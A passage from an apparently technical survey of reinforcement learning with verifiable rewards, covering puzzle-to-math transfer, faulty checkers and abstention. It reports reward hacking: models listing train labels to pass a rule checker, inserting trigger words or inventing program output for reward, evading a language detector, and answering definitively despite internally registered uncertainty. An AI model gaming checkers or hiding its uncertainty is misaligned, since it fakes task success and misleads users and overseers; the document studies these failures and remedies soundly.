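| Algorithmic tasks | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Games | Geometry | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| Logic | Graphs | 19.8 | 28.9 |
| Logic | Games | 8.4 | 7.6 |

Oddly, training on games hardly helped with a new game but added nearly 22 points in algebra. Formatting may explain part of this. The reward included a small bonus for laying out the answer correctly, and rewards jumped early in training as the policy learned to do so. A policy that learns this from games can also use it in algebra, where a right answer in the wrong place may score zero. But formatting can't explain everything, since training on algorithmic tasks improved geometry scores much more than training on games did.

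Stojanovski and colleagues also tested models on mathematics benchmarks after training them on algebra, arithmetic and geometry generators rather than logic puzzles. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 9.7 points and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct only 1.1. Each model gained half a point on GSM8K, which is less than the standard error.

### From logic puzzles to mathematics

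Four projects trained models on logic puzzles and tested whether they improved at mathematics. Xie and colleagues used one kind of puzzle. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) has checkers for 35 kinds, and *LogicPuzzleRL* (Wong, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses seven. Enigmata (2025) has 36 kinds in seven categories, according to *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026). According to *SAT-RL* (2026), Enigmata's test set contains 1,901 puzzles, from sudoku to finding checkmate in one move.

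| Project | Trained on | Tested outside the puzzles on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-RL | Under 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles | AIME and AMC competitions | 125% and 38%, relative to the starting scores |
| SynLogic | 33,000 puzzles (16,000 easier ones for the smaller model) | AIME, AMC and MATH-500 | 7 to 25 points over the base models |
| LogicPuzzleRL | Seven kinds of puzzle | Seven mathematics tests | 3.7 points on average |
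| Enigmata | Puzzles and mathematics problems | Mathematics | Not attributable to puzzles alone |

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) point out in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* that Enigmata's training included mathematics problems in both the imitation and reinforcement learning stages. Enigmata's results therefore can't separate the effects of the puzzles from those of the mathematics.

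Logic-RL trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on puzzles with three to seven people and achieved an impressive rise in accuracy on eight-person puzzles, from 1% to 67%. The mathematics result is harder to judge because a large relative gain can be small in absolute terms. For example, a rise from 4% to 9% is a relative gain of 125% but an absolute gain of only five percentage points.

SynLogic's gains depend on the comparison. Liu and colleagues started from base models, and their reward required both the right form and the right answer, so part of the gain may be formatting. Alibaba's Instruct versions of the same models already follow instructions:

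| Test | 7B base | 7B Instruct | 7B after puzzles | 32B base | 32B Instruct | 32B after puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 76.4 | 71.8 | 68.6 | 82.2 | 82.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 19.6 |

The puzzle-trained models clearly outperform the Instruct models only on AIME. The comparison is slightly unfair to the puzzle-trained models, because the Instruct models had also been trained on mathematics.

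Liu and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment that held the format constant. They trained one copy of the 32B base model on mathematics and code, and another on mathematics, code and puzzles, for the same number of steps. Adding puzzles raised the score on BBEH, a hard test of general reasoning, from 18.5 to 28.6. The gains were much smaller on AIME (34.5 to 35.8), LiveCodeBench (39.5 to 40.7) and the science questions of GPQA-Diamond (55.2 to 57.5). The puzzles therefore helped most on tests that resemble puzzles. But they also replaced some of the mathematics and code in training, and scores in those subjects did not fall.

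The average gain in LogicPuzzleRL comes from three small tests. Compared with the untrained model, the model trained on all seven puzzles solved two more of the 30 AIME problems, three more on AMC and 13 more on the Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance exam. On MATH it gained less than a point, and on GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva-MATH it did slightly worse. Each test counts equally in the average, and two extra AIME problems add 6.7 points to that test's score, so a little luck on the small tests could produce much of the overall gain.

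### Longer reasoning, familiar tests and one family of models

Training on puzzles also makes models write longer responses. In *Logic-RL*, the average response grew from 500 tokens to 2,000 over the first thousand steps. If longer reasoning helps with any hard problem, puzzles might improve mathematics scores just by making responses longer. To test this, Xie and colleagues compared two other runs. In one, accuracy rose while responses got slightly shorter, and in the other, responses grew but accuracy didn't. Longer responses are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for improvement. But the runs differed in their settings and in the difficulty of their puzzles, so extra length may still account for part of the mathematics gains.

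Contamination is harder to rule out. Newly generated puzzles are unlikely to match a test question, and Liu and colleagues found no item that appeared in both their data and the logic benchmarks. But old competition problems and their solutions are widely available online, so a model may have read them in pre-training. Puzzle training can't supply those answers, but it might make a model better at recalling them. Program-generated tests, or competitions held after the model's training data ends, would be safer evidence.

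Many of these results also come from Qwen models. Llama gained little in the Reasoning Gym experiment, which is a reason for caution about generalizing to other models, though that was a single comparison. A May 2026 study by Maniparambil and colleagues used a different family, OLMo3, and examined which reasoning habits carried over.

### Reasoning moves that training suppressed

Maniparambil and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 model on four kinds of logic puzzle, with no mathematics. The model could solve hardly any puzzles at first, so they trained it to imitate correct solutions by a DeepSeek reasoning model before starting reinforcement learning. The main test was OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each.

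The "vocabulary" in the paper's title means kinds of reasoning step, not words. A classifier labelled each passage of reasoning as one of nine kinds, such as computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis, or backtracking after a failed idea.

| Stage | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts | Hypotheses per attempt | Backtracks per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16% | almost none | almost none |
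| After imitation | 23% | 2.0 | 0.41 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 29% | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| After reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 36% | partly restored | partly restored |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model computed and checked more, in longer unbroken runs, but it proposed 70% fewer hypotheses and backtracked 80% less. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that once the model could recognize the right approach to its training puzzles, it got the most reward by carrying it through. On an unfamiliar mathematics problem, the first approach often fails, and a model that rarely backtracks gets stuck.

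Their remedy adds a bonus for correct attempts whose reasoning is improbable under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The bonus raised the share of solved problems by another 7 points, but it helped only modestly when the model had a single attempt, as it does when a user asks once.

With 100 problems, each stage's gain amounts to six or seven problems, and a repeat of the experiment could easily change it. The total gain of 20 points is more convincing. The model also improved on OMEGA, from 48.5% after imitation to 54.5% after training with the bonus. OMEGA's problems are synthetic and so less likely to have appeared in pre-training. But 7 of the 20 points came from imitating a stronger reasoner, which had presumably learned its habits partly from mathematics, so what the model discovered by solving puzzles can't explain the whole gain.

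### More environments, and some that a model writes

Training on one kind of puzzle may teach the policy a trick that works only on that kind, so Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 environments by hand, with tasks such as sorting lists, multiplying numbers and finding routes through graphs. Even sorting is a useful exercise, because the policy has to do the work in words while the checker can run code.

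Each environment adjusts its own difficulty. It starts at level 0, and once the policy has made enough attempts at the highest level available and solved at least 90% of them, the program adds a harder level. When the range of levels gets too wide, the program drops the easiest. When sorting puzzles were fixed at the two easiest levels, the policy soon mastered them and the training signal disappeared, while a fixed range of 0 to 100 left only a small share of the puzzles at a suitable difficulty. No single range would fit every environment either. When Zeng and colleagues trained on 256 environments together, the highest level reached after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12.

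They also trained on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments and tested on 50 others. All four starting models did better as the number of training environments grew. One environment can generate unlimited puzzles, so the benefit came from the variety of environments.

Training on all 400 environments also improved ProRL-1.5B-v2, the model that had stopped improving after 20,000 GPU hours. Its average over six tests of mathematics, code and logic rose by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours, compared with 0.49 points from 3,600 more GPU hours on its old data. The model had surely learned to format answers long before, so this gain is some of the best evidence that generated tasks can improve reasoning. But the 400 environments include mathematical tasks, such as finding integrals and minimizing polynomials, so some of the gain in mathematics probably came from direct practice.

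Zeng and colleagues tried having language models write the environments, but found it difficult to get clear questions, reliable generators and robust checkers without human help. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) automated the process with several filters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote eight environments for each of about 100 keywords, then judged them. To pass, an environment had to check solutions without a stored answer, or set problems that are much easier to solve with code than by hand. Its questions also had to be clear and free of loopholes. The same model then tried the puzzles, and the researchers kept an environment only if success fell as the difficulty setting rose. Of the roughly 800 environments, 418 passed all the filters.

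One of them asks for the cheapest route from the top left of this grid to the bottom right, moving only right or down and adding up the numbers along the way:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

Always stepping to the smaller neighbour gives 2 + 5 + 1 + 6 + 2 + 7 + 2 = 25. The best route goes down the left side and along the bottom, for 2 + 5 + 3 + 1 + 4 + 7 + 2 = 24. A few lines of code can find the best route by computing the lowest total for reaching each square in turn.

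The difficulty filter removes a checker that rejects every answer, because the success rate is zero at every level. The filter may miss a checker that applies the wrong rules. If the question allowed diagonal moves but the checker rejected them, bigger grids would still be harder, so the puzzle could still pass the filter. In *AutoLogi* (2025), where a language model also wrote both the puzzles and the checkers, about 3% of the checkers' results contained errors.

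After training on 16,000 of these puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 65.9 to 75.2 on BBH, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, from 82.3 to 91.4 on GSM8K and from 9.8 to 14.0 on AIME 2024. It also gained 3.1 points on BBEH, from 11.2 to 14.3, which the abstract reports as a 27% relative improvement. Formatting is a less likely explanation for these gains than it was for SynLogic, because training started from an Instruct model. The BBH result has a different weakness, because many of the keywords came from a model that was shown one problem from each BBH task. They are only a word or two long, so they wouldn't leak answers, but they may have steered the training puzzles toward the kinds of problem on the test.

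He and colleagues also found that the SynLogic paper had reported too low a BBH score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because of problems extracting its answers. They put the score at 65.9 instead of 62.7. SynLogic's 7B model scored 66.5, so the correction cuts its lead on that test from 3.8 points to 0.6.

### Where puzzles help least

A program can generate a logic puzzle because the puzzle contains every fact needed to solve it. A question about which drug to give a patient depends on facts the program would have to get elsewhere. Lu and colleagues argue in *Golden Goose* that it is unclear how a program could generate tasks for fields like medicine and economics.

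*Golden Goose* reports results that support this. RLVE was highly effective in mathematics, but the RLVE version of ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 0.62 points on science questions, compared with 3.48 for the *Golden Goose* method with similar compute. The comparison somewhat favors *Golden Goose* because its training questions are multiple choice, like those in the science test, GPQA-Diamond. SynLogic's puzzles added 2.3 points on the same test, so puzzles may still bring a small benefit in knowledge-heavy fields.

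The claim that puzzles teach general reasoning is therefore partly right. Puzzles seem to teach habits such as checking a step and keeping track of constraints, which help with other problems that a solver can work out from the information given. They don't supply knowledge of chemistry or law. None of the tests above covers open-ended work such as giving advice.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

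A program that generates its own puzzles can still check answers badly. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* reports that Enigmata's checkers for two kinds of puzzle accepted only an exact match with one stored solution, even when other solutions were valid. These false rejections are easy to fix by checking answers against the puzzle's rules instead.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a false accept in a checker that nobody had broken on purpose. Each puzzle describes some trains and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applied the model's rule to the trains and compared the predicted directions with the real ones. A model could therefore pass by listing each train's direction, as in "train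 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", without finding any rule.

GPT-5 nano listed labels on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles (74%) and found a real rule on only 3%. Under the original checker, it would have scored about 77% on these puzzles, well above GPT-5. GPT-5 is a much stronger model, and it found a real rule on half of the puzzles and listed labels only once. Some answers disguised the list as a rule, for example by saying that a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or any of several other individually named cars.

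Helff and colleagues detect the trick by renaming the trains and cars and running the answer again. The rule "A train goes east if it has a red car" still works after train 0 is renamed t1, but a list that mentions train 0 no longer works.

They found no label-listing in models that they believe had no RLVR, such as GPT-4o. That comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI's models differ in many ways and the researchers presumed which ones had RLVR. One OLMo-3 model with RLVR didn't list labels either, while a version with longer training did so on 13 of 1,000 puzzles.

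Their training experiment is better evidence of the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original checker and the other by the renaming check. With the original checker, the reward and the score under renaming rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score under renaming levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

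Renaming still doesn't test every requirement of the task. A model could describe each eastbound train by its own combination of colors and lengths, and this long list would still pass after any change of names. Testing the rule on new trains, which the generator can easily produce, would catch many such lists.

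## How a faulty checker changes what a model learns

The damage from a faulty checker depends partly on how often it errs, but more on whether the model can learn to cause the errors. One model earned full marks on puzzles about trains by listing each train's direction instead of finding a rule, because the same flaw in the checker let this work on every puzzle. Rule-based checkers for mathematics reject many correct answers, yet models trained with them still improve.

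### How random errors weaken the signal

Take a checker that errs purely by chance. Let a be its false-accept rate among wrong attempts and b its false-reject rate among right ones. A right attempt then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is:

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group. If a share q of the attempts are correct, the average reward is a + Jq. A correct attempt therefore scores, on average, J(1 − q) above the group average, and a wrong one scores Jq below it. With a perfect checker these distances would be 1 − q and q, so the checker's random errors multiply both by J.

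With 10% false accepts and 30% false rejects, J is 0.6. If the policy solves half its attempts, the average reward is 0.7 for a correct attempt, 0.1 for a wrong one, and 0.4 for the group. The advantages before scaling are therefore +0.3 and −0.3, which are 0.6 times the +0.5 and −0.5 that a perfect checker would give. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which the errors barely change here, from 0.50 to 0.49. The same error rates slow learning more on hard problems. If the policy solves only 5% of its attempts, the false accepts raise the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.34, and the signal shrinks to about 0.39 times what a perfect checker would give.

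*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) works out what this implies over a whole training run. If J is positive, accuracy should still climb toward 100%, but more slowly, taking roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. If J is zero, right and wrong attempts earn the same reward on average, and accuracy drifts. If J is negative, wrong attempts earn more, and training should drive accuracy down to zero.

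In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was trained on Python problems with some of the unit tests' verdicts flipped at random. The model scored about 12.8% before training, and each result below is an average of five runs of 1,410 steps.

| False accepts | False rejects | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
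| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results followed the predicted order, and training with a checker only slightly worse than a coin toss ruined the model. The runs were too short to show whether models trained with noisy checkers would eventually catch up. They also didn't penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. With such a penalty, the theory predicts that accuracy settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training wouldn't close the gap.

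The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because the gap between right and wrong answers is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, 70% false rejects leave nearly every reward at 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.19. With 70% false accepts, the standard deviation is about 0.44, so the same gap counts for less than half as much. The contrast is weaker in groups of eight, which this experiment used. By the same arithmetic, false rejects would do more harm than false accepts on problems that the policy usually solves.

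In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested much heavier noise in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, and flipped the reward of every attempt at 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. Training failed when they flipped the rewards for half the questions, which makes J zero.

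The starting score of 5% makes both runs look better than they were. The SynLogic project measured 64.6% for the same base model before any training, so most of the rise probably came from learning the answer format the prompt required. Measured from 64.6%, the gain is about 7 points with noise and 11 without, so the noise reduced the gain by about a third.

J also does not account for the policy. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when only 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although J was 0.4. The harm also depends on how the wrong rewards are distributed, not only on how many there are. A later study in the survey found that flipping rewards for single attempts did more harm than flipping them for whole questions, the reverse of what Lv and colleagues had expected. Flipping 10% of single attempts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up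 to 15% of whole questions lowered them by less than 2.

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended requests with reward models that were 85%, 75% or 65% accurate. If their errors were equally common in both directions, J would be 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 200 requests. The policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net 4%, or eight requests, which could easily be chance. It beat the one trained with the 65% model by a net 25%. The 65% model also gave most responses scores near 0.5, so its error rate may not explain the whole gap.

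### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Most real checker errors are systematic. A checker that misreads one notation will misread it every time, and a policy can learn to use or avoid that notation. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they had an exact checker. They added one fault at a time to the checker used in training, then measured the trained models with the exact one.

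| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Refuses half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Refuses right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
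| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered the Qwen model's score by 3.4 points, while one that accepted every response containing a particular word lowered it by 85 points.

The word itself does no harm to a sum. Under the "Certainly" rule, the models began with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. Soon nearly every attempt contained it and earned full reward, which left GRPO with nothing to compare, and progress stopped. Under the "python" rule, they learned to write a program and then invent its output, since they had no means of running it. Training reinforced the invention along with the word. (Even the plateaus at 64% and 69% are a modest achievement, because the untrained Qwen model scored 53.3% when the researchers made its sampling less random.)

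These results also show why J can mislead when it is measured before training. At the start, few attempts contain the word, so the false-accept rate is low and J is close to 1. As the policy learns to use the word, the false-accept rate approaches 100% and J approaches 0. In another test, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides. Training still went worse with the one-sided checker, probably because its reward pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

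To predict which patterns are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage that attempts containing a pattern would receive from a perfect checker. They then did 51 training runs, each rewarding a different three-word phrase. Training collapsed when the phrase was common and tended to appear with wrong answers, and plateaued when it tended to appear with right answers.

Rare phrases that accompanied wrong answers mostly disappeared. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" were about equally associated with wrong answers, but the first appeared in only 5.9% of attempts and the second in 12.8%. The model trained on "let me verify" dropped the phrase and reached 89% accuracy, while the one trained on "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions and had 2% accuracy. If the phrases were spread evenly, "let me verify" would have appeared in about 22% of groups of four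 attempts and "reason step by" in about 42%, so the rarer phrase would have left more groups without it, in which only correctness counted.

The effect of the fault also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the "python" rule applied only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, probably because a response with the word earned 0.5 on average, while a correct sum always earned 1. Accuracy rose almost as fast as with the exact checker. When the rule applied 80% of the time, the Qwen model began to collapse and then partly recovered. The fault did not harm an instruction-tuned Qwen model, which never wrote "python" during training.

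False rejects did much less damage to accuracy, but they could still change behavior. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then got better at arithmetic. An accuracy score would not reveal these changes, although an English-speaking user would notice them.

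Such faults also occur outside controlled experiments. Gupta and Joshi report that some policies have learned to give empty responses that a judge model accepts.

### False accepts that teach no general trick

Some false accepts recur every time but have little effect on what the policy learns. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the same 250 MBPP exercises for 400 steps, one rewarded by the original tests and the other by the added MBPP+ tests. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new exercises, scored by added tests, the copy trained with the MBPP+ tests finished only 0.20 points ahead (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74).

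The wrong programs that passed the original tests mostly contained mistakes that the untrained model already made, and their share did not grow during training. This makes sense if each false accept is specific to one exercise. A faulty sorting function that passes a few weak tests doesn't help the policy pass the tests of a different exercise, whereas listing labels works on every train puzzle. Zhang repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek and a Llama model, and the stricter tests again made little difference. All three models were small, however, and a more capable model, or one trained for longer, might find a trick that these did not.

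Wrong reference answers do more harm. One study that Gupta and Joshi cite used a model's own mistakes as references. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all were supposedly wrong. However, 16.4% of the "wrong" answers turned out to be correct, because the original references were incomplete or the comparison had failed, so the 9.8-point drop probably understates the harm. Bridgewater's *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) also disputes the view that RLVR can work with large amounts of noisy data.

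### Gains from random rewards

If the reward does not depend on correctness, J is zero and the policy should not improve. But Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. On AIME 2025, a newer competition, most of the gains disappeared.

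The researchers who found this effect attribute it to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 1.2 times the old value, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach because a probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping cuts off more of the upward pushes for rare tokens, so the model's common patterns become more common. Qwen2.5-Math already tends to reason in a code-like style, which apparently works well for it in mathematics.

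*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the model had already seen the test problems. Given 60% of the text of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B for only 3.8%. When the Qwen model was trained on newly generated calculations, which it could not have memorized, correct rewards produced clear gains, while random or incorrect ones brought small and unstable improvements at best.

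Other researchers argue that the bias from clipping is too small for a model to learn from, and that the gains depend on how strong the model already is. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that unsound rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task but not on others. It also reports that correct rewards led Qwen to use less code and reason more in ordinary language. Random and correct rewards may therefore raise the same score by changing the model in different ways.

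These explanations can all be partly right. Memorization explains the difference between results on old and new tests, but not how a random reward would help a model recall an answer. Clipping might explain that. Qwen's memorization can't explain Llama's gains. In a related case, Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using phrases such as "first I need to" without checking its answers. The model's score on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, then fell because its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of room to answer.

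A higher test score after training is therefore weak evidence that a proxy task taught the model anything, particularly if the model is Qwen and the test predates the model. In the random-reward study, training with the answer key raised the score by 29.1 points, but random rewards produced most of the same gain. Comparing two rewards on the same model, with the same data and number of steps, is much more informative. Gupta and Joshi recommend including runs with random rewards and format-only rewards, and using new tests and more than one family of models.

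Few studies meet that standard. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, few of the policies exceed 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from one training run or one pairing of policy and judge. This also limits what we can conclude from the survey about checker errors, though Egashira and colleagues saw the same delays, plateaus and collapses in OLMo models, including one with 32 billion parameters.

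### What the remedies achieve

Having a second checker review rejected answers gained 2 to 3 points in the studies of rule checkers. The gain is small partly because a rule checker with no false accepts and a recall of 0.9 already has a J (recall minus the false-accept rate) of 0.9, so removing every false reject would strengthen the signal by only about a ninth. There is more to gain outside mathematics, where recall can be below one half. A more accurate checker isn't always a better reward. Gupta and Joshi cite one that classified answers far better than Math-Verify but added only 0.8 points when used in training.

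A second checker can also introduce the more dangerous kind of error, accepting wrong answers. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a policy learned to exploit a trained checker that wrote out its reasoning, and the reward diverged from true accuracy around step 450. A checker that output only a verdict remained reliable.

Another method uses the second checker sparingly, to estimate how often the rules reject correct answers, and then adjusts the size of the updates to compensate. When the researchers made the rules reject answers in certain formats, rechecking about 10% of the rejections raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2. With ordinary checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction failed when the reference answers were a model's own mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rate.

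Repairing the tests removes errors at their source. Zhang found that 16 sampled solutions per exercise, collected before training, predicted where false accepts would occur with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the rewards for false accepts. In another project, an automated loop repaired 9 of 11 faulty coding tasks for $3.60. Cheap repairs are worth making because they at least make the training reward easier to interpret, but Zhang's 0.20-point difference suggests they may do little for accuracy when the policy wasn't exploiting the tests.

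Developers can also train a judge to reject the tricks a policy has found. In one experiment, this cut the average number of false accepts per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred before. A new search still found tricks that the improved judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

A trusted checker may take too many resources to run on every attempt, but occasional use can help. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty and exact checkers, and using the exact one every tenth step was enough to overcome most plateaus. Preventing the collapse from the "python" rule required the exact checker every second step. The policies usually kept producing the trigger, but they combined it with correct reasoning. Every attempt then passed the faulty checker, so the policies got no signal from it and learned only from the steps with the exact one.

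Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, checked a random 5% of responses instead. In an arithmetic task with an exploitable reward model, training on that model alone lowered accuracy from 82% to 32%. Checking 5% of responses raised it to 98%, as high as checking them all. The method starts from a predicted score, m, and corrects it whenever the trusted result, Y, is available:

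reward = m + (Y − m)/0.05 if checked, and m otherwise

Suppose a wrong response has a predicted score of 0.9. Its reward is 0.9 in 19 cases out of 20 and 0.9 − 18 = −17.1 in the other, which averages exactly 0. A policy therefore gains nothing on average from inflated predictions, because the rare corrections cancel them out. However, the corrections make the reward much noisier unless the predictions are usually close to the truth.

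Arithmetic has a perfect checker, but for a report or a piece of advice the closest equivalent may be an expert. Each of Egashira and colleagues' runs had 500 steps of 256 attempts, or 128,000 attempts. Checking 5% of them would take 6,400 expert reviews, and experts don't always agree.

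## The tendency to give a definite answer

Even with a checker that makes no mistakes, training can teach a model to guess when it shouldn't. If every training question has an answer and "I don't know" gets no reward, a guess never scores lower than that, however unlikely it is to be right. The model may then keep guessing when a question has no answer, or when a user would rather be told that the answer is uncertain.

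### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. If the policy has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)c

This is more than the 0 for declining when

p > c/(1 + c)

In ordinary RLVR, c is 0 and so is the threshold, which means that any answer with some chance of being right is worth giving. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday, right about one time in 365, beats declining. If c is 1, answering pays only when the policy is more than 50% likely to be right, and if c is 9, only above 90%. (School exams that deduct marks for wrong answers use the same arithmetic.)

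Under GRPO, this makes the policy more likely to answer. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, two are right, three are wrong and three decline. With c at 0, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six attempts gets −0.58, so training discourages declining as much as a wrong answer. But the advantages of the five attempts that answered add up to +1.73, and those of the three that declined add up to −1.73, so the policy becomes more likely to answer. With c at 1, each attempt that declined gets +0.16 instead, and the policy becomes slightly less likely to answer, which is the right direction because only two of its five answers were correct.

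### Fewer refusals after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and told it in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals also fell substantially for the other models and on two other sets of unanswerable questions.

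In one example, a blackboard shows a run of consecutive positive integers. Someone erases one of them, the average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the solver has to find the erased number. The original problem says that the numbers start at 1, so they must run to 69 and the erased number is 7. Without that fact, they could also run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

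*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) covers a much wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets and includes over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. For example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at a prescribed dose of 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A response counts as abstaining if it points out the missing weight, expresses uncertainty or asks for more information. A judge model decides whether each response abstains, and its decisions matched human labels 88% of the time.

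Two reasoning models abstained 24% less, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. However, both had learned to reason by imitating worked examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The *Tulu 3* models provide a better test because their developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question while the models learned from examples and preferences, then got worse after RLVR. Kirichenko and colleagues saw the same pattern in the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

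The models often seem to detect the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning than in the final answers, which were still definite. Letting one model reason for longer made it more accurate but no better at abstaining, and sometimes worse. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but don't report it. If that is right, part of the remedy is to get models to express this uncertainty in their final answers.

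Telling a model the penalty for an error doesn't seem to be enough to make it abstain when unsure. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models of the time questions in arithmetic, medicine and science, and told them they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. A model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 points per question, whereas declining them all would score 0. Kirichenko and colleagues had more success with a prompt that described the situations in which a model should abstain, perhaps because it is easier to recognize a missing fact than to estimate one's own chance of error.

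### Training on questions without answers

The simplest remedy is to put unanswerable questions in the training set and reward the policy for declining them. Shi and colleagues had a language model remove or blur key facts in competition problems, then replaced 10% of the training problems with these altered ones. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after ordinary training. On most tests of answerable mathematics, its score fell modestly or not at all. It dropped from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems, and stayed at 72% on MATH-500. The smallest model declined only 4% of the unanswerable word problems when altered problems made up 10% of its training set, so it needed a larger share of them.

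The habit of declining also carried over to unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of these after training, up from 9%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. But they didn't test any answerable factual questions, so the model may have just learned to decline most questions outside mathematics. The training data also contained errors. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and found that about 13% failed to meet the standard.

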